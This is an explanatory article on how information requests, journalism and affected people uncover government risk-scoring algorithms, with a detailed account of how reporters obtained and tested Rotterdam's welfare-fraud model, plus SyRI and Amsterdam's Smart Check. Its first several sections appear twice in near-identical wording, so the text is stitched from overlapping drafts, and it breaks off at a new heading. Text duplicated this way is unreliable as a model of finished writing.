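# Public records requests, journalism and affected people as outside checks on government algorithms

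## How outsiders can learn that an agency uses an algorithm

Welfare agencies cannot check every claim by hand, so many use software to choose which claimants to investigate. The software typically compares each claimant with past cases and produces a risk score, a number that ranks people or claims by the predicted likelihood of fraud, error or another outcome. Caseworkers then start with the highest-ranked cases. This is one example of a government algorithm, which is software that makes or shapes an official decision about a person. It can be anything from a fixed formula to a machine-learning model that learns its rules from old records. Immigration services and child protection agencies also use government algorithms, often without announcing it.

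A woman on housing benefit might get a letter asking her to come to an interview and bring three months of bank statements, while her neighbour, with the same rent and a similar income, gets none. She could ask her caseworker why, but the caseworker may have only a name on a list. If it occurs to her that the agency may have scored her, she could ask for the data it holds on her. A journalist or campaign group could request the agency's documents on fraud checks. If the agency cuts her benefit, a lawyer could challenge the decision and press for an explanation in court.

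How far outsiders get depends partly on what the agency has already made public. If it has never mentioned scoring claimants, nobody outside has a reason to ask about it. If an annual report mentions using "data analytics" against fraud, outsiders still don't know how the system works, but they can at least put a name or a subject in their questions. Jake Hurfurt, who runs investigations at the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, described the problem of undisclosed systems as a catch-22 at an event held by mySociety, which runs a British website for making information requests. Under data protection law, he said, an affected individual generally has to bring the challenge, and people cannot challenge a system they have never heard of. Journalists, researchers and campaigners therefore have to uncover these systems.

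### The steps of an information request

Outsiders' main tool is the information request, which asks an agency for official documents under a freedom-of-information law. Americans call it a public records request. The requester describes what they want, and the agency has a deadline to answer. It may release the documents, release them with passages blacked out, or refuse if it can cite a legal ground. A ground that concerns the content of the documents is called an exemption. After a refusal, the requester can usually ask for an internal review, in which the agency reconsiders its decision. After that, the dispute goes to a regulator, a higher authority or a court outside the agency.

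In the UK, the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* gives any person the right to be told in writing whether a public authority holds the information they ask for, and a separate right to receive it. The first right is important for finding undisclosed systems, because an agency that refuses to release a document may still have to admit having it. The agency is exempt from this duty too if confirming or denying would itself cause the harm that an exemption is meant to prevent. Authorities normally have 20 working days to respond, according to the London borough of Newham's *Responding to your request*.

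The UK's Freedom of Information Act does not include an internal review, and the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reviews its own refusals under a code of practice. But ICO caseworkers use a checklist that rules out most complaints from people who have skipped the review, so in practice it is compulsory. After the review, the requester has six weeks to complain to the ICO and can appeal its decision to the First-tier Tribunal, according to the ICO's *What to do if you are dissatisfied with the response*.

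The Dutch law, the Wet open overheid (Woo), replaced the older Wob on 1 May 2022, according to Rijksoverheid's manual for civil servants, *Rijksbrede instructie voor het behandelen van Woo-verzoeken*. Under the text in Staatsblad's *Wet open overheid* (2022), anyone may request information without giving a reason, disclosure is free, and the agency must decide within four weeks, or six for large or complicated requests. If a request is too vague, officials must help the requester narrow it. A dissatisfied requester has six weeks to file a written objection with the same agency. This is the last step in Gemeente Zundert's guide for residents, *Het Woo proces in acht stappen*, but the requester can then go to the administrative court. Gabriel Geiger, who leads work on algorithms at the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, told the mySociety audience that Dutch agencies commonly take six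 months to handle requests, despite the legal deadlines. The Woo also exempts agencies from the automatic penalty that Dutch law otherwise imposes for late decisions, though a requester can still ask a court to set a date.

Denmark has the shortest deadline on paper. Under the *Act on openness in administration*, in force since January 2014, an agency should answer within seven working days unless the nature or complexity of the case prevents it. Complaints go to whichever authority hears appeals on the underlying matter, which normally has 20 working days to decide. The act excludes databases from the right of access, but anyone may demand a description of a database that officials use in handling cases, including the types of information it contains and their sources. A requester may therefore be able to learn what data a scoring system could draw on without seeing any documents about the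 scoring. An expert committee set up in February 2024 was still working on a revision of the act in mid-2026.

In the US, the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers only federal agencies. They have 20 working days to respond to a request, with a possible extension. A requester who is refused appeals first to the head of the agency and can then sue in federal court. States, counties and cities mostly run welfare, policing and child protection, and their records are covered by each state's own law, with its own deadlines and exemptions. A few states let only their own residents request records.

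### Why requests about algorithms fail

Exemptions are either absolute or weighed. An agency may withhold any document covered by an absolute exemption, however useful the public would find it. Under a weighed exemption, the agency must compare the harm of disclosure with the public interest in it, and may withhold the document only if the harm is greater. A regulator or court can redo that comparison.

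The same document can be absolutely exempt in one country and subject to a public-interest test in another. Under the British act, authorities must weigh the public interest before withholding information under the sections on national security, law enforcement or commercial interests. Separate sections give absolute exemptions to information about the security services and information that someone gave the authority in confidence. Under the Dutch Woo, the absolute grounds include harm to the security of the state and business data that a company gave the government in confidence, while agencies must weigh the grounds that protect the detection of crime and the work of inspectors. A Dutch journalist who asks for a vendor's technical description thus has a harder legal case than one who asks how the agency picks people for inspection. The American federal act has no general public-interest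 test, but since 2016 agencies have had to foresee actual harm before relying on most of its exemptions.

The most natural ground for welfare and immigration agencies to withhold information is crime prevention. They worry about "gaming", which Alexandra Sinclair, a research fellow at the legal charity Public Law Project, defines as changing one's behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm without changing the thing it tries to measure. For example, a claimant who knew that a recent change of address raised the score might not report one. The relevant exemption in British law, section 31, covers general methods as well as particular investigations, and also immigration controls, according to ICO guidance. But the agency has to explain how disclosure would cause harm. ICO's *How should we apply the prejudice test?* divides this into three questions: which protected interest is at stake,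 whether disclosure would cause the harm, and how likely the harm is. Agencies sometimes fail this test. When someone requested information about deportation flights, the Commissioner accepted that the Home Office was protecting a legitimate interest, but found no harm in revealing the ratio of guards to passengers.

Sinclair argues that agencies cite the risk of gaming to withhold all kinds of information, though the risk applies to only some of it. People cannot change their ethnicity or nationality to please a model, and they gain little by lying about facts that the agency checks independently. Knowing which factors count is also of limited use without knowing their weights, and banks already publish the factors behind credit scores on that basis. Her argument is weakest for factors that rest on a claimant's own word, where a list alone might help a dishonest applicant. I think it is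 strongest for statistics about results, because a fraudster would learn almost nothing from a table of how often the software selected each age group.

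## How outsiders can learn that an agency uses an algorithm

Welfare agencies cannot check every claim by hand, so many use software to choose which claimants to investigate. The software typically compares each claimant with past cases and produces a risk score, which ranks people or claims by their predicted likelihood of fraud, error or another outcome. Caseworkers then start with the highest-ranked cases. This is one example of a government algorithm, meaning software that makes or shapes an official decision about a person. Government algorithms range from fixed formulas to machine-learning models that derive their rules from old records. Immigration services and child protection agencies use them too, often without announcing it.

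A woman on housing benefit might get a letter asking her to come to an interview and bring three months of bank statements, while her neighbour, with the same rent and a similar income, gets no letter. She could ask her caseworker why, but the caseworker may have only a name on a list. She could ask the agency for the data it holds on her, if it occurs to her that the data might include a score. A journalist or campaign group could ask for the agency's documents on fraud checks. If the agency cuts her benefit, a lawyer could challenge the decision and press for an explanation in court.

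How much outsiders can learn depends partly on what the agency has already made public. If it has never mentioned scoring claimants, nobody outside has a reason to ask about it. If an annual report mentions using "data analytics" against fraud, outsiders can at least ask about that. Jake Hurfurt, who runs investigations at the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, described the first situation as a catch-22 in a talk for mySociety, which runs a British website for making information requests. He said that under data protection law an affected individual has to bring the challenge, but people cannot challenge a system they have never heard of. Finding these systems therefore falls to journalists, researchers and campaigners.

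### The steps of an information request

Outsiders' main tool is the information request, which asks for official documents under a freedom-of-information law. Americans call it a public records request. The requester writes to the agency describing what they want, and the agency has a deadline to answer. It may release the documents, release them with passages blacked out, or refuse. To refuse, it must cite a legal ground, which lawyers call an exemption when it concerns the content of the documents. The requester can then usually ask for an internal review, in which the agency reconsiders its refusal. After that, the dispute goes to a regulator, a higher authority or a court.

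In the UK, the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* gives any person the right to be told in writing whether a public authority holds the information they request, and the right to receive it. The first right is important for finding undisclosed algorithms, because an agency that refuses to release a document may still have to confirm that it exists, though some exemptions remove that duty too. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, according to *Responding to your request* by Newham Council in London.

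The British Act does not include an internal review, and the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reviews its own refusals on the basis of a code of practice. In practice, though, the review is close to compulsory, because the checklist for ICO caseworkers rules out most complaints from people who have skipped it. After the review, the requester has six weeks to complain to the ICO and can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal if dissatisfied with the ICO's decision, according to its *What to do if you are dissatisfied with the response*.

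The Dutch law is the Wet open overheid, or Woo, which replaced an older act, the Wob, on 1 May 2022, according to Rijksoverheid's manual for civil servants, *Rijksbrede instructie voor het behandelen van Woo-verzoeken*. Under the text in Staatsblad's *Wet open overheid* (2022), anyone may request information without giving a reason, disclosure is free, and the agency must decide within four weeks, or six if the material is large or complicated. According to Gemeente Zundert's guide for residents, *Het Woo proces in acht stappen*, a dissatisfied requester has six weeks to file a written objection with the same agency. The requester can then go to the administrative court. But Gabriel Geiger, who leads work on algorithms at the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, told the mySociety audience that Dutch agencies commonly need six months. The Woo also exempts agencies from the automatic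 penalty that Dutch law otherwise attaches to late decisions, though a requester can still ask a court to set a date.

Denmark has the shortest deadline on paper. Under the *Act on openness in administration*, in force since January 2014, an agency should answer within seven working days unless the nature or complexity of the case prevents it. Complaints go to the authority that hears appeals on the underlying matter, which normally has 20 working days to decide. The right of access does not cover databases, but anyone may demand a description of a database that officials use in handling cases, including the types of information it contains and their sources. A Danish requester may therefore be able to learn what data a scoring system could draw on without seeing any documents about the scoring. An expert committee began work on a revision of the act in 2024 and had not finished by mid-2026.

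In the US, the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers only federal agencies, which have 20 working days to respond, with a possible extension. A requester who is refused records appeals first to the head of the agency and can then sue in federal court. States, counties and cities handle much of welfare, policing and child protection, and each state's records law applies to them, with its own deadlines and exemptions. A few states let only their own residents request records.

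### Why requests about algorithms fail

An exemption may be absolute or weighed. If a document falls within an absolute exemption, the agency need not disclose it, however useful the public would find it. Under a weighed exemption, the agency must compare the harm of disclosure with the public interest in it, and can withhold the document only if the harm is greater. A regulator or court can redo that comparison.

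The same document can be absolutely exempt in one country and subject to a public-interest test in another. Under the British act, the exemptions for national security, law enforcement and commercial interests must be weighed against the public interest, although information from the security services and information given to the authority in confidence are absolutely exempt under other sections. Under the Dutch Woo, harm to the security of the state is an absolute ground for refusal, and so is business data that a company gave the government in confidence, while the detection of crime and the work of inspectors require weighing. A Dutch journalist who asks for a vendor's technical description therefore has a harder legal case than one who asks how the agency picks people for inspection. The American federal act has no general public-interest test, but since 2016 agencies have had to foresee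 some actual harm before relying on most of its exemptions.

Crime prevention is the most natural ground for welfare and immigration agencies to refuse disclosure. They worry about "gaming", which Alexandra Sinclair, a research fellow at the legal charity Public Law Project, defines as changing one's behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm without changing the thing it tries to measure. For example, a claimant who learned that a recent change of address raised their score might not report one. In British law, the relevant exemption, section 31, covers general methods as well as particular investigations, and extends to immigration controls, according to ICO guidance. But the agency has to explain how the harm would come about. ICO's *How should we apply the prejudice test?* breaks this into three questions: which protected interest is at stake, whether disclosure would really cause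 the harm, and how likely the harm is. Agencies sometimes fail this test. When someone asked about deportation flights, the Commissioner accepted that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had a legitimate interest to protect, but found no harm in revealing the ratio of guards to asylum seekers.

Sinclair argues that agencies cite the risk of gaming to justify withholding information in general, when that risk applies to only some of it. People cannot change their ethnicity or nationality to get a better result. They are unlikely to lie about facts that the agency checks independently, and a list of factors is of limited use to them without the weights. Banks already disclose the factors behind credit scores on that basis. Her argument is weakest for factors that rest on a claimant's own word, where a list alone might help a dishonest applicant. It is strongest for statistics about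 results, which she does not discuss. A table of how often the software picked out each age group, for example, would be almost no help to a fraudster.

Trade secrets come up because many agencies, especially small ones, buy their software. Vendors guard the data and logic of their products, as Joshi (2021) observed in *Freedom of Information Law in the Age of Opaque Machines*, and most freedom-of-information laws protect this secrecy. Hurfurt encountered the problem with Xantura, a British firm that supplied councils with software that sorted housing benefit applicants into high, medium and low risk. The firm withheld the full list of factors even from the councils, saying that disclosure could reveal its trade secrets, so councils were demanding extra evidence from people without being able to say why.

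That case overlaps with another common one, in which the agency says it does not hold the document. According to Joshi, the designers may never have written the documentation, or may never have passed it on to the agency that uses the system. The law offers partial remedies. In the UK, information that a contractor holds on an authority's behalf counts as the authority's own, so much depends on the contract. In the Netherlands, an agency must demand documents it was legally required to have. Neither rule helps if nobody tested the software or recorded the results.

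Cost limits let agencies refuse the broad requests that people make when they do not know what exists. Newham may refuse a request that would cost more than £450, or 18 hours of staff time at the standard £25 an hour; central departments have a limit of £600. Danish agencies may refuse a request that would take unreasonable resources. The Woo has no such limit, but officials must discuss with the requester what to handle first when a request is very large. Agencies cite national security less often for welfare software, although Hurfurt recalled the UK's welfare department doing so during a tribunal case and called the argument nonsense.

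It is hard to say how often each ground succeeds. Joshi cites figures showing that four important British departments granted only one request in five in full, but these cover requests on every subject.

### What other routes can reach

A journalist can start without any legal right at all. Geiger's practice is to put a few harmless questions to the press office: which programs the agency uses, what they are called, what type of data goes in, and whether a private company is involved. The answers let him name things in his requests, which makes them harder to reject as too broad. This matters more in some countries than in others. He contrasts the UK, where a requester can simply ask what a program is called, with the Netherlands, where the request has to be for a document. (The Woo is slightly looser than that, since a requester may name a subject, but the right extends only to information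 that already exists in documents.)

He then requests records in three rounds, because in his experience an agency that gets the whole list at once tends to stop cooperating and release nothing. He first asks for documents that any large IT project should have, such as the contract and the impact assessment, in which the agency sets out the system's risks to privacy or equality. Next he asks for caseworkers' manuals, the full list of variables with their weights, and the agency's own performance tests. Finally, he asks for the code, the training data and the model. But at Dutch speeds, three rounds could take 18 months.

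Journalists also have sources inside agencies, and an agency sometimes shows them material it would never publish. The Woo lets an agency open exempt information to journalists or scholars for research, on condition that they pass nothing on without its prior decision. Breaking that condition is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, so a reporter may learn something this way but be unable to publish it.

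The woman with the letter has rights that no journalist has. Under data protection law, she can make a subject access request for the data an organisation holds on her. In the Netherlands, the Woo gives her a separate claim to documents about herself. In Denmark, under the *Public Administration Act of Denmark* (1985), a party to a case can demand to see its documents. She can use these rights to seek her own score, whereas a general request should never release an identifiable person's score. However, according to ICO's *When can we refuse to comply with a request?*, organisations may withhold all or part of the data where an exemption applies. She also has to suspect something before she will ask. Some governments have tried to remove that obstacle with registers, which are public lists of the algorithms their agencies use, and with notice duties, which oblige an agency to tell people that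 an algorithm played a part in a decision about them.

A lawsuit can force an agency to explain how it uses an algorithm. In an American civil case, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions, some under oath, during a stage called discovery. A lawyer can ask the official who runs the software how it works, and a technical expert can examine it. Trade secrecy gives vendors less protection here, because a judge can order their material disclosed only to the other side's experts. English courts reviewing a government decision seldom order discovery, but the government owes the court a duty of candour about how it reached the decision. In either country, someone with a grievance has to sue, and secrecy orders or a settlement can keep the public from learning what the lawyers found.

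### Five levels of disclosure

Because these routes yield such different things, a scale for how much outsiders know about a system is useful. Suppose the woman lives in Aldermouth, an invented town whose council scores every housing benefit claim.

| Level of disclosure | What outsiders know in Aldermouth |
|---|---|
| 1. That the system exists | The council uses software to score claims. |
| 2. Its purpose and data | The score predicts errors in claims, from rent, household size, changes of address and late forms. |
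| 3. Its test results | Of every 100 claims the software flagged last year, 30 contained an error. It flagged single parents twice as often as other claimants. |
| 4. The model itself | Researchers have a working copy. They can enter made-up claimants, change one detail at a time and see how the score moves. |
| 5. One person's own score | The woman scored 83 out of 100, and the council writes to everyone above 75. |

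Figures like those on single parents appear in fairness analyses, which test statistically whether a system selects some groups more often, or more often wrongly, than others. These figures are not enough to show whether the software is unfair, because single parents' claims might contain more errors. Judging fairness would require the share of wrong flags in each group.

The levels run roughly from easy to hard, but people don't always reach them in order. The woman might get her own score through a subject access request while the council still refuses to say what went into it. Researchers might obtain the model but be unable to tell her anything about her case, because claimants' records are rightly private. The exemptions that block disclosure also differ by level. An agency can seldom argue that admitting a system exists would help criminals, but it can object to releasing a model's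 weights on the grounds that people could game the system and that the weights are trade secrets.

Each of the Dutch, Danish, British and American cases fits somewhere on this scale. Its position should be read alongside who found the system and how long the agency had been using it by then.

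## How Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model was obtained and tested

The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. They must report changes in their income or household, and the city investigates up to 6,000 of them a year to check that they do. In 2017 it began using a machine-learning model to help choose whom to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. The model supplied up to a third of each year's cases, according to Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), a copy of a WIRED story. Officials picked the rest at random or by theme, such as single men in a certain neighbourhood.

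Some of the people selected only had to send in bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, and one mother watched them go through her laundry and count the toothbrushes. An official review upheld her complaint. In 2019 the city issued 2,400 penalties, which could mean a fine or the loss of all benefits.

The model's existence was public, but outsiders had no way to check claims that it was unbiased. Accenture advertised it in a white paper as a way to get "unbiased citizen outcomes", and Richard Moti, the alderman responsible for welfare, told the broadcaster VPRO that there was no bias in its input or output.

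### The 2021 review

The first critical examination of the model was *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), published in April 2021 by Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's own audit office, four years after the model went into use. WIRED's main story, copied in Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), mistakenly says the Dutch government commissioned the review and credits the Netherlands Court of Audit with its analysis of the variables. The interior minister also named Rekenkamer Rotterdam in answers to parliament, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2022). The national court had published a study of central government's algorithms in January 2021, which may explain the confusion.

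The auditors found that the city had no complete list of its algorithms and nobody with overall responsibility for them. The city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than the methods they replaced. For the welfare model, the auditors could not trace how officials had settled ethical questions, and they concluded that claimants had no good way to see what part the model played in an invitation to an interview. They also warned that some variables could bias the results by acting as proxies. Low literacy, for example, could stand in for a migrant background.

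Within days, the trade union federation FNV (2021) and a civil-rights platform asked the city council to stop profiling residents until it was clear whether this was lawful. The city's executive accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations. In August, Moti published a letter listing the model's 315 variables and how heavily it relied on each. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) later analysed the letter. On a scale where age, the most important variable, scores 100, the number of days since the city had imposed a Dutch-language requirement scored 15 and being a woman scored 10. The city dropped sex and several language variables that year but kept age, the number of children and the mother's age when she had her first child.

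The city then stopped using the model. Lighthouse Reports dates this to mid-2021 and WIRED to late 2021, while the national Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients* gives an end date of February 2022. Van Schie and colleagues write that Rotterdam discontinued the model in 2023 after the reporters' investigation, but by then it had been idle for at least a year. In 2023 the city was still working on a replacement, and Gemeente Rotterdam (2023) answered a councillor's questions about the privacy regulator's concerns over the new model. So it was a municipal watchdog, which is not one of the three outside channels, that prompted the city to stop, while the reporters showed what the model had done.

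### How the reporters obtained the model

Lighthouse began its campaign in 2021. It sent more than 100 information requests across eight European countries, according to Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), although Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) gives the number as "a dozen". The reporters wanted the training data (the past cases from which a model derives its rules), the source code (the program that builds the model) and the model file (the finished model, which turns a person's details into a score). Most agencies sent only fragments or nothing. Only Rotterdam released all three, and it released the training data by accident.

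The city's first reply contained the source code, the list of variables with their relative importance, evaluations of the model's performance and a handbook for data scientists. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes the partial audit that Lighthouse and VPRO published from this material in December 2021. When the reporters read the code, they noticed that the model file was missing, so they could see how the city had built the model but could not score anyone with it.

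The reporters needed another year to get that file. The city cited the crime-detection exemption and the risk that claimants would game the model. The reporters answered, as Sinclair does, that claimants cannot change most of the characteristics involved, including their age. Meanwhile, they negotiated with officials. The city offered to make artificial data for training a similar model, and later to let them run tests on the real data in its basement, on a computer with no network connection, but it withdrew both offers. Whenever officials stopped responding, the reporters filed new requests, which slowly produced more documents.

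In September 2022 an independent committee heard the reporters' objection. The chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model file as a PDF, which suggests how unfamiliar the subject was, since a model file is useful only when loaded into the right software. Days later, the city agreed to hand it over. The reporters believe they would never have got it through the formal procedure alone, and WIRED mentions the prospect of a court case. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said that Rotterdam wanted to be open and to learn from others. All three accounts may be true. Because no court ruled, people who later ask Dutch agencies for model files cannot cite a judgment from this case.

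The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page with charts showing how each variable was distributed. In the code behind the page, the reporters found the records of 12,707 people. The records had no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but they included details such as the length of each person's relationship and whether psychological problems kept them from working. The city confirmed the mistake, reported it to its privacy officer and asked the reporters to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the reporters decided to keep the records until publication, relying on the exemptions for journalism in European data protection law, and to publish only an artificial version. That choice is defensible, but the claimants had no say in it, and someone who knew a claimant well could probably recognise them from a few dozen such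 details.

The effort took nearly two years. Feathers (2023) points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public did not have a full picture of how the model worked until six years after its introduction.

### How a claimant's file became a score

The training data covered 12,707 claimants whom the city had already investigated. Each had a label, "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and "yes" included honest mistakes. From these cases the software built 500 decision trees one after another, each meant to correct the errors of those before it. A decision tree is a series of questions, up to nine in this model, such as whether the person is a woman. Each answer determines the next question, and every path ends in a number. To score a claimant, the software runs their data through all 500 trees, combines the resulting numbers and scales the total to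 a value between 0 and 1.

Each answer determines the next question, so the same fact can raise one person's score and lower another's. In a simplified tree that WIRED drew, a woman gets questions about her children and her relationship, while a man gets different ones. This meant no one could work out from Moti's list of weights how much being a woman added to a score, so the reporters needed the model file.

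The variables ranged from how much contact a person had with the welfare office to whether they played sports. Fifty-four of them recorded caseworkers' judgements, for example of someone's appearance. For some of these, the software turned any remark in the comment field into a 1 and a blank into a 0, so praising a claimant's motivation had the same effect as complaining about it. The manual for caseworkers did not mention that the model used their notes.

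The city ranked all claimants by score and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest, passing over some it had checked recently, so no particular score triggered an investigation. The city's code classed the top 10 per cent as high risk, and the reporters used the same cut-off. They calculated it from the training data, in which about half the people had broken a rule, compared with only about 21 per cent of a random sample of claimants. Scores were therefore higher in the training data than in the real population, which made the cut-off higher too. The reporters tried several other cut-offs and got similar results.

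### Changing one detail at a time

The reporters ran two tests on each variable. The first, called statistical parity, compared real groups, for example the share of women and the share of men who scored above the cut-off and were flagged as high risk. A model passes if the two shares are equal. If it fails, the reason may be something other than gender, since the women in the data might, for instance, be younger.

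For the second test, they made two copies of the dataset, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in scores had to come from gender. Where variables depended on each other, such as being a parent and the number of children, they changed them together. They also repeated the tests on artificial data, in case the model scored its training cases differently from new ones.

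**Gender.** The copy in which everyone was a woman had 1.25 times as many people above the cut-off as the copy in which everyone was a man. Average scores differed by almost 0.02. Between the real groups of men and women, the gap was only 0.01, so other characteristics partly hid the effect of gender. The reporters suggest that women may have had better Dutch, which would have lowered their scores. In the artificial data, the model flagged men slightly more often than women until the reporters held everything else equal.

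Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. But when the reporters set everyone in the data to have one child and changed nothing else, the share of people above the high-risk cut-off was only 1.09 times its normal level. Most of the gap therefore came from things that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship.

About 20 of the model's variables concerned language. People whose records showed poor Dutch on all of them were 2.2 times as likely to be above the cut-off as people with good Dutch. Someone who had not met the language requirement was more than 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as someone who had met it 720 days earlier. These variables are the model's strongest proxies for ethnicity, though imperfect, since the model flagged Turkish speakers less often than average. The language code was 0 for about half the people in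 the data, and the city could not explain what 0 meant.

The model relied most heavily on age. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with the youngest scoring highest. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

To show how small effects add up, WIRED started with the profile of a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed it step by step into that of a single mother with money problems. In a list of 30,000 claimants ranked from lowest to highest score, anyone ranked above 27,000 was at risk of an investigation.

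| Change | Places moved | Position on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Typical man, aged 30 | | 16,815 |
| Becomes a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Is single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

A similar series of changes turned the same man into an Arabic-speaking migrant who shared a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood and whose caseworker doubted he would find a job. These changes moved him to position 28,746. The positions are approximate because the city gave the reporters only the average and spread of real scores, so they simulated the other 30,000 scores. The model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man.

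### What the audit left open, and the city's reply

The accidental release did not include the fraud labels, and the city refused to supply them. This is the audit's most serious limit, because without the labels the reporters could not work out how often the model was wrong about each group. Even the labels might not have settled whether the model was fair, because the city had chosen some past cases from tips or by targeting particular groups, and it finds more violations where it looks harder. The reporters also note that changing one detail at a time can produce improbable people, such as a pensioner with a toddler, and that the city retrained the model every year, while they had only the version from 2020 and 2021. About 70 per cent of its variables had been in the first version.

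The city's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that found a violation, the model would have found about 32 violations per 100 investigations, compared with 21 for random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh, but the gain was small for a system that used 315 details about each person.

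The reporters gave the city three weeks to respond to their results, which it called "pertinent, instructive and partly recognizable." The city said it had also found bias in its own tests and had changed the selection of variables four times before giving up. It now regarded the Dutch-language variables as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it noted that some Dutch-born residents also have low literacy. De Rotte stressed that a human consultant always made the decision about benefits, and said the city was now selecting people at random.

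The city is less candid in its entry in the national register, last changed in July 2024. In the machine-translated English version, the city writes that the algorithm does not process data that could directly lead to discrimination, "such as nationality, age or health status". But age was the most important variable on Moti's list, which also included medical exemptions and psychological problems. The city may have been describing a revised model. It classes the system as high-risk, yet the space for an impact assessment reads "Field not filled in", although the reporters list a privacy impact assessment from Rotterdam among the documents they received.

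Some claimants obtained their own scores through subject access requests, which also helped the reporters establish which of their interviewees the model had flagged. One man, whom WIRED calls Oran, spent three years in court to overturn an accusation of fraud. The city took five months to send him his scores for 2018 and 2019. They put him in the top 15 per cent, but his file showed that the city had picked him in a check on single men, not through the model. Pepita Ceelie, whom the model did select, entered her details into the reporters' reconstruction and saw her score rise from 0.35 to 0.64. The largest jump came when she changed the gender from male to female.

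### SyRI, where the model stayed secret

The Dutch government had its own fraud-detection system, Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI). Under a law in force from 2014, municipalities and national bodies such as the tax authority could combine their data on the residents of a chosen area. Software then compared the data with a risk model and flagged people who seemed worth investigating. The law was public and listed 17 categories of data, including tax, housing, debts, education and civic integration, but the risk model and its indicators were secret. On the scale of disclosure, the law gave outsiders the first level and much of the second, and the government withheld the rest.

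Information requests did not get past that barrier, but they were more useful for finding out where the authorities used similar methods. After the childcare benefits scandal, Lighthouse Reports asked the city of Utrecht whether it used algorithms to predict welfare fraud. According to Lighthouse's *The Algorithm Addiction*, Utrecht replied that it did so only in Overvecht, a low-income district. The documents showed that national benefit, tax and employment agencies were also involved, with methods much like SyRI's. Lighthouse and VPRO then found that the authorities had singled out dozens of poor neighbourhoods across the country.

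A coalition of civil-rights groups and two well-known writers, joined by FNV, took the state to court over SyRI. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim and that the government may use new technology for it. But it found the law too opaque and too hard to verify to strike the fair balance required when the state intrudes on privacy. The state had withheld the risk model even from the judges, saying people could game it if it were disclosed, so the court could not check how the software reached its results. Residents could not check either, because the law did not require the authorities to tell them that SyRI had processed their data. The judges also saw a risk of discrimination, since the authorities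 had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. Without the model, the judges could not tell whether the government had dealt with that risk.

The court struck down the SyRI legislation largely because nobody could check whether the system discriminated against people. It did not find that the system had done so. The argument that people would game the model if they knew how it worked had helped the government keep it from the public, but that secrecy weakened the government's case in court. The government did not appeal, but the ruling covered only the SyRI legislation, and Rotterdam went on using its own model for more than a year.

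### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In early 2023 the Lighthouse reporters asked Amsterdam for documents, code and data on Smart Check, a welfare model it was developing. Lighthouse Reports says the city complied at once, which surprised the reporters until they read the documents. Amsterdam had worked hard to make the model fair and easy to explain, and had made considerable progress. The case is unusual, since an agency that has never tested its model has much less reason to disclose it.

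Smart Check screened new applications for benefits. It used only 15 variables, none of which directly recorded gender or ethnicity, and sent applications with a score above 0.56 to an investigator. The reporters still needed real outcomes, but privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records. The two sides agreed that the reporters would design the tests, and the city would run them on its own computers and share only totals. For each group, these showed how many people the model had rightly and wrongly flagged, and how many it had rightly and wrongly passed over. The reporters could therefore get the error rates that had been missing in Rotterdam.

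The city first tried the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The original version's results show why error rates matter.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
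| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harsher on Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. An imperfect model generally cannot equalize all these measures at once when groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating. Amsterdam chose to equalize the second, reasoning that wrongful investigations do harm and that groups should share that burden equally. It then reweighted past cases in the training data according to whether the applicant had a Western nationality, and most of the difference disappeared.

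From June to August 2023 the city used the adjusted model on all incoming applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had aimed for fewer, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. In late November the city announced that it was shelving the project.

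The reporters published their analysis in 2025. They traced the model from its first training to the failed pilot and showed that reducing the bias against migrants had made the results worse for full-time parents. They acknowledge that having to trust the city's figures was a weakness of their method. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results. The reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports.

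## Dutch childcare benefits and student grants, where lawyers noticed the pattern

In Rotterdam, outsiders knew a model existed and spent nearly two years obtaining it. Two national Dutch cases began instead with people accused of fraud. Their lawyers noticed what the clients had in common, and outsiders learned only later what part software had played in selecting those clients.

### Childcare benefits: the false accusations

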